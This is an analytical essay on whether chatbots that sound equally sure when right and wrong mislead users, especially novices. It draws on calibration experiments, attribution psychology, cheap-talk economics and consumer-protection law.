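Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit regular chatbot users and ask them whether chatbots usually sound less sure when they are wrong. The argument is about those who answer no. The researchers would then tell all participants that an assistant is right 80 percent of the time on a certain kind of question, and have them read 40 of its answers to questions of that kind.

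The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four versions of the assistant, which would give the same answers in different words:

- always plain ("The limit is eight tablets");
- always emphatic ("The limit is definitely eight tablets");
- always hedged ("I think the limit is eight tablets");
- plain in 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and hedged in the rest.

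After each answer, participants would estimate the chance that it was right and rate how sure the assistant seemed. They would earn money for accurate estimates.

The always-hedged version matters because every answer has a tone. Even a bare "eight tablets" is unhedged, so researchers can't test an answer without a tone, but they can check whether two constant tones have the same effect. If people judge a tone by how the speaker uses it, their estimates should be near 80 percent for all three constant versions and about 92 percent for plain answers from the fourth. If people instead treat a constant plain tone like a person's, their estimates will be near 92 percent for the always-plain version too.

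The rating of how sure the assistant seemed would distinguish cancellation from discounting. If people give the always-plain and always-hedged versions the same 80 percent but say the plain one seemed much surer, its tone still conveyed confidence and they discounted it, like the liar's neighbours. If they instead say the two seemed equally sure, the tone no longer conveyed confidence, as premise 3 claims.

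Comparing the first few answers with the last few would show whether people need time to notice that the tone never changes. Researchers could adapt the design of *Learning to Trust* (2026) to test whether feedback speeds this up. In that experiment, 200 people saw an AI's judgement of which colour of moving dots was most common, along with its confidence as a percentage, and had to say whether the AI was right. Four groups saw confidence that was reasonable, too high, too low or reversed. Adding a fifth group, in which the AI always reported the same confidence, would test a constant signal, although a percentage is more explicit than a tone.

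The new experiment would need a few hundred people in each group. For example, if individual estimates typically differed from the group's average by about 20 points, 250 people per group would give researchers a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference. They would also have to look at individual estimates, because an average of 86 percent for the always-plain version could mean that everyone had discounted the tone by half, or that half the group had ignored it completely and the other half had treated it like a person's.

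## What changes when people are told the confidence is unreliable

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but a few researchers have told people that an AI's confidence was unreliable and recorded what they then did with its advice.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in which participants guessed whether each photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People get this right about 65 percent of the time without help. After each guess, an AI named a city and gave its confidence as a percentage, and participants could change their answer.

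The AI was right on 70 percent of the photos in every group, but the researchers set its average confidence at 70 percent for one group, 80 percent for a second and 60 percent for a third. Each group had 42 people, who did ten practice photos, answered questions about the AI and then did 30 more photos.

### Before and after the warning

In the first experiment, participants got no warning and no feedback. Of the 42 people with the overconfident AI, only 11 (26 percent) recognised that it was overconfident, and most of the others thought its confidence was about right. Participants had little chance of noticing, because an AI with 80 percent confidence should have got eight of the ten practice photos right, and this one got seven, but they never found out which seven.

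Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' logic-puzzle study weren't warned that the confidence labels could be unreliable either. On a four-point scale of usefulness, they rated advice 2.09 on average when its confidence label was misleading and 2.21 when it was accurate.

Failing to notice the AI's overconfidence led to worse decisions in the photo task. Overreliance, measured by switches to the AI's wrong answers, was 41 percent with the overconfident AI and 28 percent with the well-calibrated one. Advice from the overconfident AI improved people's accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the well-calibrated AI.

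For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 126 new people and told each group what kind of AI it had. The group with the overconfident AI read a page explaining that the AI's confidence exceeded its accuracy, with the example of an AI that states 90 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they understood. After each practice photo they learned whether their answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate the AI had been. They again got no feedback on the 30 main photos.

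This time 31 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (74 percent) recognised the problem. The other 11 didn't, even though they had ticked the box. Overreliance fell from 41 to 32 percent, close to the 29 percent among people with the well-calibrated AI. But underuse rose from 73 to 80 percent, and the gain in accuracy was 8 points, hardly better than before.

The underuse rate looks alarming partly because it seems to include photos where the participant had already chosen the AI's correct answer and had no reason to switch. If we assume that people who changed an answer switched to the AI's, we can still use the rate and the accuracy gains to estimate how many answers each person changed over the 30 photos.

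| AI | Warning and feedback | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |
| Well calibrated | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 points |

People who knew their AI was overconfident made slightly fewer bad changes than people with the well-calibrated AI, so they had fully corrected for the extra confidence. But they also missed about one and a half good changes each, which cancelled most of the benefit.

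One reason may be the example on the warning page, which described a gap of 20 points between confidence and accuracy. The real gap was 10, so anyone who took the example literally would have corrected too much. The other reason is that people trusted the AI's answers less, as well as its confidence. Their trust in its predictions was 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2 in the group without the warning, although the AI was equally accurate for both groups. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they should have given less weight to the AI's confidence and left their starting odds alone, but they seem to have lowered both.

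The results from the group with the underconfident AI make this explanation more plausible. These people learned that their AI was right more often than it claimed, which was a reason to follow it more. But they trusted its predictions less than the group without the warning did (4.4 against 5.0), and there was no clear increase in how often they followed its advice. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social rules to machines, so they see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

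Comparing the two experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within each one. Li and colleagues assigned people to an AI at random within each experiment, but ran the second one later with different people. In the overconfident groups, for example, 12 percent had a master's degree in the first experiment and 36 percent in the second. The groups were also small, so the 0.8-point difference in accuracy is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 4.

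The warning came with feedback, so the results can't show what either would have done alone. The AI gave its confidence as a number beside a coloured bar, and the number varied by up to 15 points between photos. A user who knows that a chatbot always sounds equally confident has different information and might respond differently.

### Feedback without a warning

The dot experiment in *Learning to Trust* separates the effect of feedback from the effect of a warning, because participants received only feedback. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so looking harder didn't help, and the AI was right only half the time. Participants could do better than chance only by working out what the AI's confidence meant.

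Over 50 rounds, people with the overconfident AI went from judging its answers correctly 55 percent of the time in the first ten to 87 percent in the last ten. They accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first but only 19 percent by the end, when they accepted 92 percent of its right ones. This correction was precise, unlike the one in the photo task.

The researchers describe what people learned with a simple equation:

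log-odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds that the AI states

Suppose the AI states 90 percent confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, and the reader's baseline trust is zero. A reader with a sensitivity of 1 accepts those odds. At a sensitivity of one half, the odds shrink to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. At a sensitivity of zero, the reader's belief depends only on baseline trust.

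People with the overconfident AI learned to lower their baseline trust a great deal, but their sensitivity to its confidence rose. This was the right response because the AI's confidence, though inflated, still separated right answers from wrong ones very well. A person who accepted only answers above about 75 percent confidence would rarely have gone wrong. A chatbot with a constant tone offers no such cut-off, so its users would need to match their baseline trust to its record and reduce their sensitivity to zero.

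In the group whose AI was more confident when it was wrong, 44 percent of participants never learned to use the reversed signal well. Like everyone else, they began by trusting higher confidence more, but by the end their estimated sensitivity to it was near zero, averaging 0.01. Ignoring the signal was a mistake in their case, since they could have read it backwards. But it suggests that people can stop responding to an AI's confidence, at least after 50 answers with an immediate correction each time. A person asking a chatbot about medicines, news and recipes doesn't get that kind of feedback.

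### Warnings on the screen

Most users get only a line on the screen saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. In *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024) had 594 participants read a conversation with a mock-up chatbot. The researchers varied how authoritative the chatbot sounded and whether participants were first told that it might give inaccurate information.

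Warning people that the chatbot's answers might be wrong had no clear effect on their trust in it, but an authoritative style increased their trust. People who trusted the chatbot more also had more favourable attitudes afterwards towards what it discussed. However, the warning was general, so it gave people no particular reason to ignore the style.

*Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on disclaimers attached to scientific texts written by AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference compared with none, but a disclaimer about AI's limitations made the text seem more credible, as did one about its strengths. Perhaps readers take an admission of limits as a sign of honesty. If so, a company could increase trust in its chatbot's answers by adding a more candid notice, without improving the answers.

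These studies measured what people thought of a chatbot or a text. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured what people did. They gave 400 participants two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and two photos of jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms:

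- unchanged;
- with a disclaimer encouraging people to verify it;
- with the uncertain words highlighted;
- rewritten as guidance that didn't state the answer directly.

The three altered forms tended to reduce overreliance, but mostly by making people follow less advice overall, including good advice. Li and colleagues found the same effect. Only the disclaimer made people better at telling when to follow the AI, and only on the logic questions. Those answers may have been easier to verify, because a logic question contains everything needed to check an answer, while nobody can count the hidden beans in a photo. This explanation is a guess, since there were only two questions of each kind.

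Participants also reported a bigger rise in confidence after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on people's use of AI advice, also highlights this result. A person who sees a warning and decides to trust the answer anyway may feel they have been careful, even if they checked nothing.

### Assigned essays and paid advisers

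Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people can be influenced by a signal they have good reason to ignore. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave American students a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked what its writer really believed. Some students thought the writer had chosen which side to defend, while others knew an instructor had assigned it.

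On a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour), readers gave these average estimates in the first experiment:

| Who chose the side | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42 |
| An instructor | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21 |

The difference in the second row was half as large as in the first, so on average readers discounted an assigned essay by half, like the reader at 0.86 in the earlier arithmetic. The difference would have been close to zero if they had treated the essay as no evidence of its writer's views.

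Later researchers have replicated the basic effect many times. In *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) gave about 7,000 people an essay for or against the death penalty and told them that the writer had not chosen the side. Readers still inferred very different beliefs depending on which side the essay took. This version of the task came from *Cultural Variation in Correspondence Bias* (Miyamoto and Kitayama, 2002), which found that Japanese students drew weaker inferences than Americans when the essay showed little conviction.

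Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, explained the effect as a correction that people begin but don't finish. They argued that people first take behaviour at face value and then adjust for the circumstances, which takes effort. They showed viewers silent clips of a nervous-looking woman and told some of them that she was discussing embarrassing subjects. Those who also had to memorise the list of subjects made less allowance for them, even though the list explained her nerves. Similarly, a user could know that a chatbot's tone means nothing and still be influenced by it when tired, in pain or in a hurry.

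Inferring a writer's views from an assigned essay isn't necessarily irrational, because someone who writes a fluent defence of Castro on demand may be more sympathetic to him than someone who struggles to write one. Similarly, a user who has heard only that chatbots sound too sure doesn't know that they sound equally sure in every answer. As far as that user knows, a sure answer could still be somewhat more likely to be right, so it's reasonable to discount the confidence only partly.

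In Jones and Harris's experiment, the writer gained nothing by persuading the reader. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied advisers who did. Students estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from an adviser who had examined it closely. The researchers paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some of the advisers more when the estimate was higher, and told some of the estimators about this incentive.

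When the estimators didn't know about the payments, these advisers suggested about $20 on average and the estimators settled on about $17. When everyone knew, the advisers suggested about $24 and the estimators settled on about $18. The estimators took about $6 off the advice instead of about $3, but the advice had risen by about $4.

Cain and his colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2011 study of house prices. Other researchers have not always found that disclosure does harm. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) stated their result in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*.

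Much of the harm in the coin experiment came from the advisers, who exaggerated more once the estimators knew about their incentives. That part of the result doesn't apply to chatbots, because a chatbot doesn't sound surer when a notice appears under the text box. But the estimators also had trouble because they knew which way the advice was biased but not by how much, and a user who is told only that a chatbot is "overconfident" has the same problem.

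### No discount, a partial one or a blunt one

How people respond to a warning depends heavily on its content. General warnings often leave their opinion of an AI unchanged. In the photo task, a specific warning about overconfidence, together with some feedback, made people more cautious, but about right answers as well as wrong ones. Only long practice with immediate feedback led people to correct precisely, and in that experiment the AI's confidence was still a good guide once they had learned to read it. The experiments on essays and coins suggest that without such practice, people correct for only part of a signal's influence.

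The same person can discount a chatbot's sure tone only partially and bluntly mark down its overall reliability, so that the two errors hide each other. Suppose a reader knows that a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time. After a warning about overconfidence, the reader lowers that figure to 73 percent, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. The chatbot's sure tone still carries half its usual weight, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which brings the odds back to about 4 to 1. The reader's confidence is now 80 percent, which matches the chatbot's record only because the two errors cancel out.

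The effect of discounting all the AI's answers alike depends on what people use instead. In the photo task they had only their own guesses, which were usually worse. A user who distrusts "eight tablets" can check the leaflet, and doing the same when the chatbot had correctly said six would take only a minute. But a user who has learned that chatbots always sound sure may decide to wait when one correctly says that a swollen face after a new medicine needs urgent treatment.

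## New users and other readers who do not know

Even if most users learned to ignore a chatbot's confident tone, the chatbot would still use that tone with everyone, including people who hadn't.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot one question about a medicine. The chatbot always sounds sure, and 20 percent of its answers are wrong. 900 of the people are informed readers who ignore the tone and are 80 percent confident in their answer. The other 100 are *novice users*, people who haven't yet learned that a chatbot's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. They interpret the tone as they would a person's and are 92 percent confident. Anyone less than 90 percent confident checks the leaflet.

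| | Informed readers | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 900 | 100 |
| Confidence in the answer | 80% | 92% |
| Check the leaflet | 900 | 0 |
| Receive a wrong answer | 180 | 20 |
| Act on a wrong answer | 0 | 20 |

The 20 novices would have checked if they had ignored the tone. A survey could easily miss them, because the average confidence of all 1,000 people is 81 percent, only one percentage point above the chatbot's accuracy.

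The tone matters here because people check below a threshold that lies between 80 and 92 percent. If the threshold were 95 percent, the novices would check too. If it were 75 percent, nobody would check, and 200 people would act on wrong answers whatever the tone.

Premise 3 covers only users who expect chatbots to sound overconfident, so the example doesn't contradict it. But the fact that 900 users know about the overconfidence can't cancel what an answer implies to the 100 who don't. Those 100 also have little chance to learn about it from the others. A newcomer at a poker table can see the other players laugh at a bluff, but most people use chatbots alone.

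### Who the novices are

People new to chatbots are the obvious example of readers who do not know about the overconfidence. Their confidence is probably higher than 92 percent, because that figure is for people who know the chatbot is right four times in five. A beginner who thinks it is right nine times in ten, and treats its tone like a person's, would be 96 percent confident. Some of this may wear off, since Colombatto and Fleming found that people overestimated a machine's confidence less as they watched it, but new users keep arriving.

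Children may stay novices for longer. A child may have heard at school that AI makes things up without realising that its made-up answers sound the same as its accurate ones. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) quotes a finding from a 1964 toy advertising case that children are "unqualified by age or experience" to expect that claims may be exaggerated or untrue. Children are also less able to check an answer against a source such as a medicine leaflet, which even adults find hard to read.

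Other people know that chatbots make mistakes but don't realise that this includes the subject they are asking about. A lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing court cases may think the problem is limited to legal research and trust the chatbot about medicines. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites research showing that people may struggle to generalise a chatbot's successes and failures from one field to another. People who are new to a subject may also not notice when they should check an answer. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally makes people stop and think, especially if they are novices.

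The last group may know all about chatbots but not realize that they are reading a chatbot's answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about the painkiller, ignores how sure it sounds, and texts his sister "It's eight tablets". She takes this as his own statement and assumes he has looked it up. Nothing in the message gives her a reason to discount it, so no context cancels the implied confidence. He is partly to blame for leaving out where he got the figure. But if the chatbot had written "I think it's eight, but check the leaflet", he might well have copied that too. A notice under the chat window is not copied along with the answer.

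Labeling a post as a chatbot's doesn't always keep readers from taking it as fact. xAI's chatbot Grok posts on X under its own name, and one of its posts contained a false claim about the German campaign group Campact. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a Hamburg court saw no sign that X users would stop reading such posts as factual claims just because a chatbot wrote them. The court also thought readers would take Grok's statements more seriously because Grok had described them as based on facts.

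### Whether knowing about AI helps

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) starts from the expectation that people who understand AI better are safer. In its framework, students with higher AI literacy use chatbots no less, but they check and question the answers more. Results from other studies are less encouraging.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

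In one of the studies, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and rated how far they would use it for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting what it wrote unchanged). Students who got ten fewer questions right gave ratings about half a point higher. In another, 401 people reported how often they had used various AI tools in the past six months, and those with lower test scores had used them more.

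Novices may therefore be common among chatbot users, but this doesn't show that they believe what they read. In another study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and were more afraid of it. They still wanted to use it more, apparently because it seemed magical to them. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humour, and looking up a dose may be one of those tasks.

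Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, looked at how well people judge their own work with a chatbot. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic questions from the law-school admission test, with ChatGPT open beside them. On average, the participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. Their actual score was better than the 9.5 that a larger group had scored without AI in an earlier study, but slightly worse than the 13.7 that ChatGPT got alone.

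People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was only 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in overestimation. The correlation may also reflect personality, since people who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their scores. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and using it in practice, had no clear relationship with overestimation. So knowing more about AI didn't visibly reduce overestimation, though it may not have increased it either.

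Practice during the session did not seem to help either. Beforehand, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would get 16.5 of the 20 questions right. After working through all 20 with it, they guessed 17.7, but the actual score was 13.7. A second study, with 452 people and a bonus for accurate self-assessment, found the same overconfidence. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question, so they seldom challenged its first answer.

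Fernandes and colleagues didn't measure how long people had been using chatbots, or how they interpreted ChatGPT's tone. A finding by Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), is more relevant to tone. People who searched for information mainly with a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several said the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

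Teaching may work better than experience, but the results are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. It cites a 2025 study, co-authored by Aru, in which a short course did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

### When the speaker knows that some readers are credulous

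*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) presents an economic model in which a speaker sends one message to both informed and credulous listeners. The speaker knows the true value of something and wants the audience to think it is somewhat higher. Credulous listeners take the message literally, while informed listeners know how much the speaker exaggerates and can work out the true value.

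For example, a financial analyst knows that a share is worth £100 but wants investors, on average, to value it at £102. Her exaggeration has no effect on the informed investors, so the credulous ones have to raise the average by themselves. If they are a tenth of the audience, they must overvalue the share by £20, so she publishes a value of £120. Kartik and colleagues derive the general rule:

message = true value + speaker's bias ÷ share of credulous listeners

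The table applies this to 1,000 investors who each buy one share at the price they think it is worth.

| Credulous investors | Published value | Overpaid by each | Overpaid in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | £104 | £4 | £2,000 |
| 100 | £120 | £20 | £2,000 |
| 50 | £140 | £40 | £2,000 |

The informed investors always pay £100. As more people learn to see through the analyst, the total overpayment stays the same but falls on fewer people, each of whom loses more. If chatbots behaved like this analyst, wider knowledge of their overconfidence would make things worse for the remaining novices.

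Confidence, unlike a share price, has an upper limit. Kartik and colleagues note that when a scale has a top, speakers near it run out of room to exaggerate and all send the same message. A source 85 percent sure and one 99 percent sure might both say "definitely", and even an informed listener couldn't tell them apart. Readers of a chatbot that always sounds sure have the same problem.

But the model assumes a speaker who knows the truth and exaggerates to influence people. A chatbot need not do either. Its overconfidence can come from its training, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, without any plan to exploit anyone. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) model a speaker who is no better informed than the listener. They base it on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of the bullshitter, who, unlike a liar, pays no attention to the truth. A chatbot that sounds equally confident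 whether or not it has good grounds is closer to this speaker than to the analyst.

If a chatbot's tone doesn't respond to its audience, then halving the number of novices in the first example from 100 to 50 also halves the mistakes, from 20 to 10. But a company could bring back some of the analyst's behaviour if it chose between versions of its chatbot by how much new users liked them, and new users liked confident answers. The chatbot could then end up with a tone that suited the least informed part of its audience.

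### Whose reading counts

Whether the chatbot in the first example is misleading depends on which readers matter. If the standard is the *typical* reader, the chatbot isn't misleading, because nine people in ten ignore its tone. Companies appeal to something like this standard when they say that users generally know better. But the same standard would also excuse a chatbot that misled 499 people in 1,000.

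The FTC uses another standard, the *reasonable* reader. Under its policy, an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and a practice that misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is deceptive. The policy gives no percentage, but it quotes a 1963 decision under which a seller isn't liable for a misunderstanding that is both unreasonable and confined to a few unrepresentative people, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

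The novices' mistake is more reasonable than that, because they interpret a chatbot's plain statement as they would a person's, which usually works with people. Tedone expects this interpretation to become more common. She argues that the more people trust AI, the more likely they are to take its answers as accurate without checking, whatever the disclaimers say. If so, the Georgia court's view that a reasonable user would not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact may become harder to defend.

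American law used to protect an even wider group. The textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* quotes an appeals court's remark that the law exists for the public, including "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Before 1983 a claim needed only the capacity to deceive to count as deceptive, so the 100 novices would have had a strong case.

A third standard considers vulnerable readers the speaker could have foreseen. When a company aims its claims at children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand them. In one case, sellers offered seriously ill people trips abroad for an operation that didn't exist. The rule can also lower the standard, because the agency judges drug advertisements aimed at doctors by what doctors know. By the same reasoning, a confident tone might be acceptable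 in a reference tool for pharmacists but misleading in a homework helper for ten-year-olds.

Most chatbots are meant for everybody, so this rule may not apply to them, but their marketing could change that. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from aiming AI products at people who know little about AI and stressing how magical the products seem. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary of the research, warns that this could lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do. A company that followed the advice would be choosing novices as its audience, so it could hardly defend its chatbot's tone by saying that informed people ignore it.

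The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers practices that affect a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this. The trader doesn't have to target the group deliberately. Chatbot companies can foresee that some users will be new. It is less clear that new users are an identifiable group, although a company knows when each person opened an account.

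Even if novices soon learn that chatbots are overconfident, they may act on an answer before then. A person who asks about a painkiller on their first day with a chatbot may take the tablets long before learning that it sounds surer than it should. Similarly, under the FTC's policy, a seller who makes first contact with a buyer through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

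Regulators have so far concentrated on general warnings. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated the chatbot providers DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI over how they told users about invented answers. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the authority's concerns about DeepSeek included a generic warning that appeared only in English. The companies agreed to put permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window, so Italians who don't read English can now at least learn that these chatbots make mistakes. The authority closed the cases without finding that anyone had broken the law.

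### What it would cost to hedge

The usual reply is that no speaker can prevent every misreading. The judge in the Walters case accepted a similar point about mistakes, holding that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make them, the ABA Journal reports. Otherwise, she wrote in a passage Goldman quotes, a company like OpenAI "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all".

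That is a good reply to a demand for perfect answers, which no company can meet. Changing a chatbot's wording is much easier, so whether the reply works against that demand depends on how much the change would burden everyone else.

Suppose the chatbot in the first example hedged every answer. If the novices then checked the leaflet, they would make 100 extra checks and catch 20 mistakes. At a minute per check, each mistake would take five minutes to prevent, which is well worth it for a dose but probably not for a pub quiz.

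But the hedges would mislead novices in the other direction. The person they have in mind hedges 70 percent of wrong answers and only 10 percent of right ones. If novices read the chatbot's hedges the same way, they would be only 36 percent confident in answers that are right 80 percent of the time. Their confidence would be 44 points too low, whereas the sure tone had made it 12 points too high. This would do little harm to novices who could check the answers, but others might reject good advice.

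The best chatbot for novices would hedge as often as the person they have in mind. It would then hedge 14 of the 20 wrong answers they receive and eight of the 80 right ones. The novices would be 92 percent confident in the unhedged answers, and this time their confidence would match the answers' accuracy. They would act on six wrong answers instead of 20.

Once informed readers had learned the new pattern, they too would be 92 percent confident in unhedged answers and would stop checking them. They would make 702 fewer checks, but 54 of them would act on a wrong answer. Across all 1,000 people, the number acting on mistakes would rise from 20 to 60, although the tone would no longer mislead anyone. People asking about a dose may want to check answers whenever their confidence is below 95 percent, instead of 90.

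Current chatbots may not be able to hedge this well. At the rate Sadi and colleagues found, 15 of the 20 novices with a wrong answer would still see no hedge.

An easier step would be to tell people, when they open an account, that the chatbot sounds just as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. Reading this would take informed users a few seconds. Kartik and colleagues make a similar case for separating financial analysts from the bankers whose deals they might want to promote, which would protect credulous investors without affecting those who already see through the analysts. Some novices would ignore the notice or overreact to it, as people did in the photo task. It would not reach a child using a parent's account, or the woman whose brother texted her "It's eight tablets".

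## What remains wrong if nobody is misled

If the notice reached everyone and everyone believed it, users would know that the chatbot sounds as sure when it is guessing as when it has good grounds, and they would give its tone no weight. The tone would no longer mislead anyone, but the chatbot could still be a poor adviser, and perhaps a dishonest one.

### A tone that carries no information

Economists study situations like this as *cheap talk*. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and can send any message without penalty. The receiver then makes a choice that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much the receiver can learn when the two want different things.

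Sometimes the receiver learns nothing. If the chatbot is the sender and its tone is the message, this can happen as follows:

1. The chatbot sounds sure whether it has good grounds or is guessing.
2. The user knows this, ignores the tone and gives every answer the same 80 percent chance of being right.
3. Because the user ignores the tone, the chatbot would gain nothing by hedging its guesses.
4. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so both carry on.

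Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and Wolitzky (2024) says in *Lecture 4* that every cheap-talk game has one. In this equilibrium, the user has no false belief about the chatbot's confidence.

The user can still come to harm. Suppose the painkiller question is one of the hard ones for the earlier chatbot, which gets 90 percent of the easier questions right and half of the hard ones. The leaflet is in another room, and the user will fetch it only if their confidence in the answer is below 70 percent. Their confidence is 80 percent, which matches the chatbot's overall accuracy, so they take eight tablets. If the chatbot had hedged its answers to hard questions, their confidence would have been 50 percent and they would have fetched the leaflet.

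The loss is easier to measure over many questions. Suppose the staff of a care home ask the chatbot 1,000 questions a year, a quarter of them hard, and have time to check 250 answers. The chatbot gets 75 of the easier questions and 125 of the hard ones wrong. If the staff have to choose which answers to check at random, they will find about 50 of the 200 mistakes. If the chatbot hedged on the hard questions, they could check those 250 answers instead and find 125 mistakes.

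Weather forecasters have long known that a forecast can be calibrated and still be useless. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

### When a sender has reason to hedge

Equilibria other than babbling are possible. Crawford and Sobel showed that a sender can often convey something true but vague by revealing only which of several ranges the facts fall into.

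Suppose the chance that an answer is right could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely, and the chatbot knows the figure. Users want to trust each answer exactly as much as it deserves. The company wants them to trust it 10 percentage points more, but no more than that, because users who trust bad answers too much eventually leave. If users believed exact percentages, the company would add 10 points to each one, and users would stop believing them. Two tones can still work, with the chatbot hedging any answer below a cut-off:

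cut-off = 50 − 2 × extra trust the company wants

If the company wants 10 extra points of trust, the cut-off is 30 percent. Hedged answers are right 15 percent of the time and plain ones 65 percent, and users trust each kind to that degree. For an answer exactly at the cut-off, the company wants 40 percent trust, which is 25 points from either figure, so it has no preference between the two tones. It prefers the plain tone for answers more likely to be right and the hedge for those less likely. If the company wants 25 extra points or more, no cut-off works and only babbling is possible.

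There is also some reason to expect the more informative outcome when both are possible. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) proposes a test that an equilibrium fails if the sender with the worst news would rather admit it. Under babbling, users give every answer a 50 percent chance of being right. If a company knows an answer is certainly wrong but wants users to give it 10 percent, it would rather admit the error, which lowers their estimate to zero, because zero is closer to 10 than 50 is. Babbling therefore fails the test. If the company instead wants them to give it 30 percent, babbling passes, because 50 is closer to 30 than zero is.

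So a company whose interests are close to its users' could make its chatbot's tone informative. Wolitzky's lecture also covers a sender who always wants the receiver to say yes. A company that simply wanted users to accept every answer would be such a sender, and its chatbot's tone could never be informative.

### Misleading by omission, or only unhelpful?

The chatbot leaves out something the user needs. On Ellin's account this is unhelpful but not misleading, even though it may look like deception by omission, because the user with the painkiller has drawn no false conclusion from it.

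Being unhelpful can be a serious fault in someone whose job is to help. Suppose a pharmacist sometimes gives doses from memory and never says when. Her regular customers know this, so they aren't deceived. They could still complain that she knew which figures were shaky and didn't tell them.

That complaint applies only if a chatbot can distinguish its guesses from its better answers. Current models seem able to do this at least a little, since the hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted were somewhat informative. If a model can't do it at all, a constant tone conceals nothing, and users can only ask for a better model.

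### Habits that go out of date

Users who have learned to ignore a chatbot's tone have learned how that chatbot behaves, and its maker may change that behavior. Suppose an update makes the chatbot hedge as novices expect a person to, in 70 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, without making it more accurate. The table compares two users before and after the update.

| | Before: every answer | After: unhedged answer | After: hedged answer |
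|---|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of being right | 80% | 92% | 36% |
| User who ignores tone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| User who reads tone like a person's | 92% | 92% | 36% |

Out of 1,000 answers, 220 are hedged, and 140 of those are wrong. The user who judged the chatbot's reliability correctly before the update now overestimates the chance that a hedged answer is right by 44 percentage points. The novice, whom the old tone misled, now judges the reliability of every answer correctly without having learned anything.

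The same thing happens to someone who uses one assistant at home and another at work. And chatbots' calibration can change quickly, as the tests on AI-generated faces showed.

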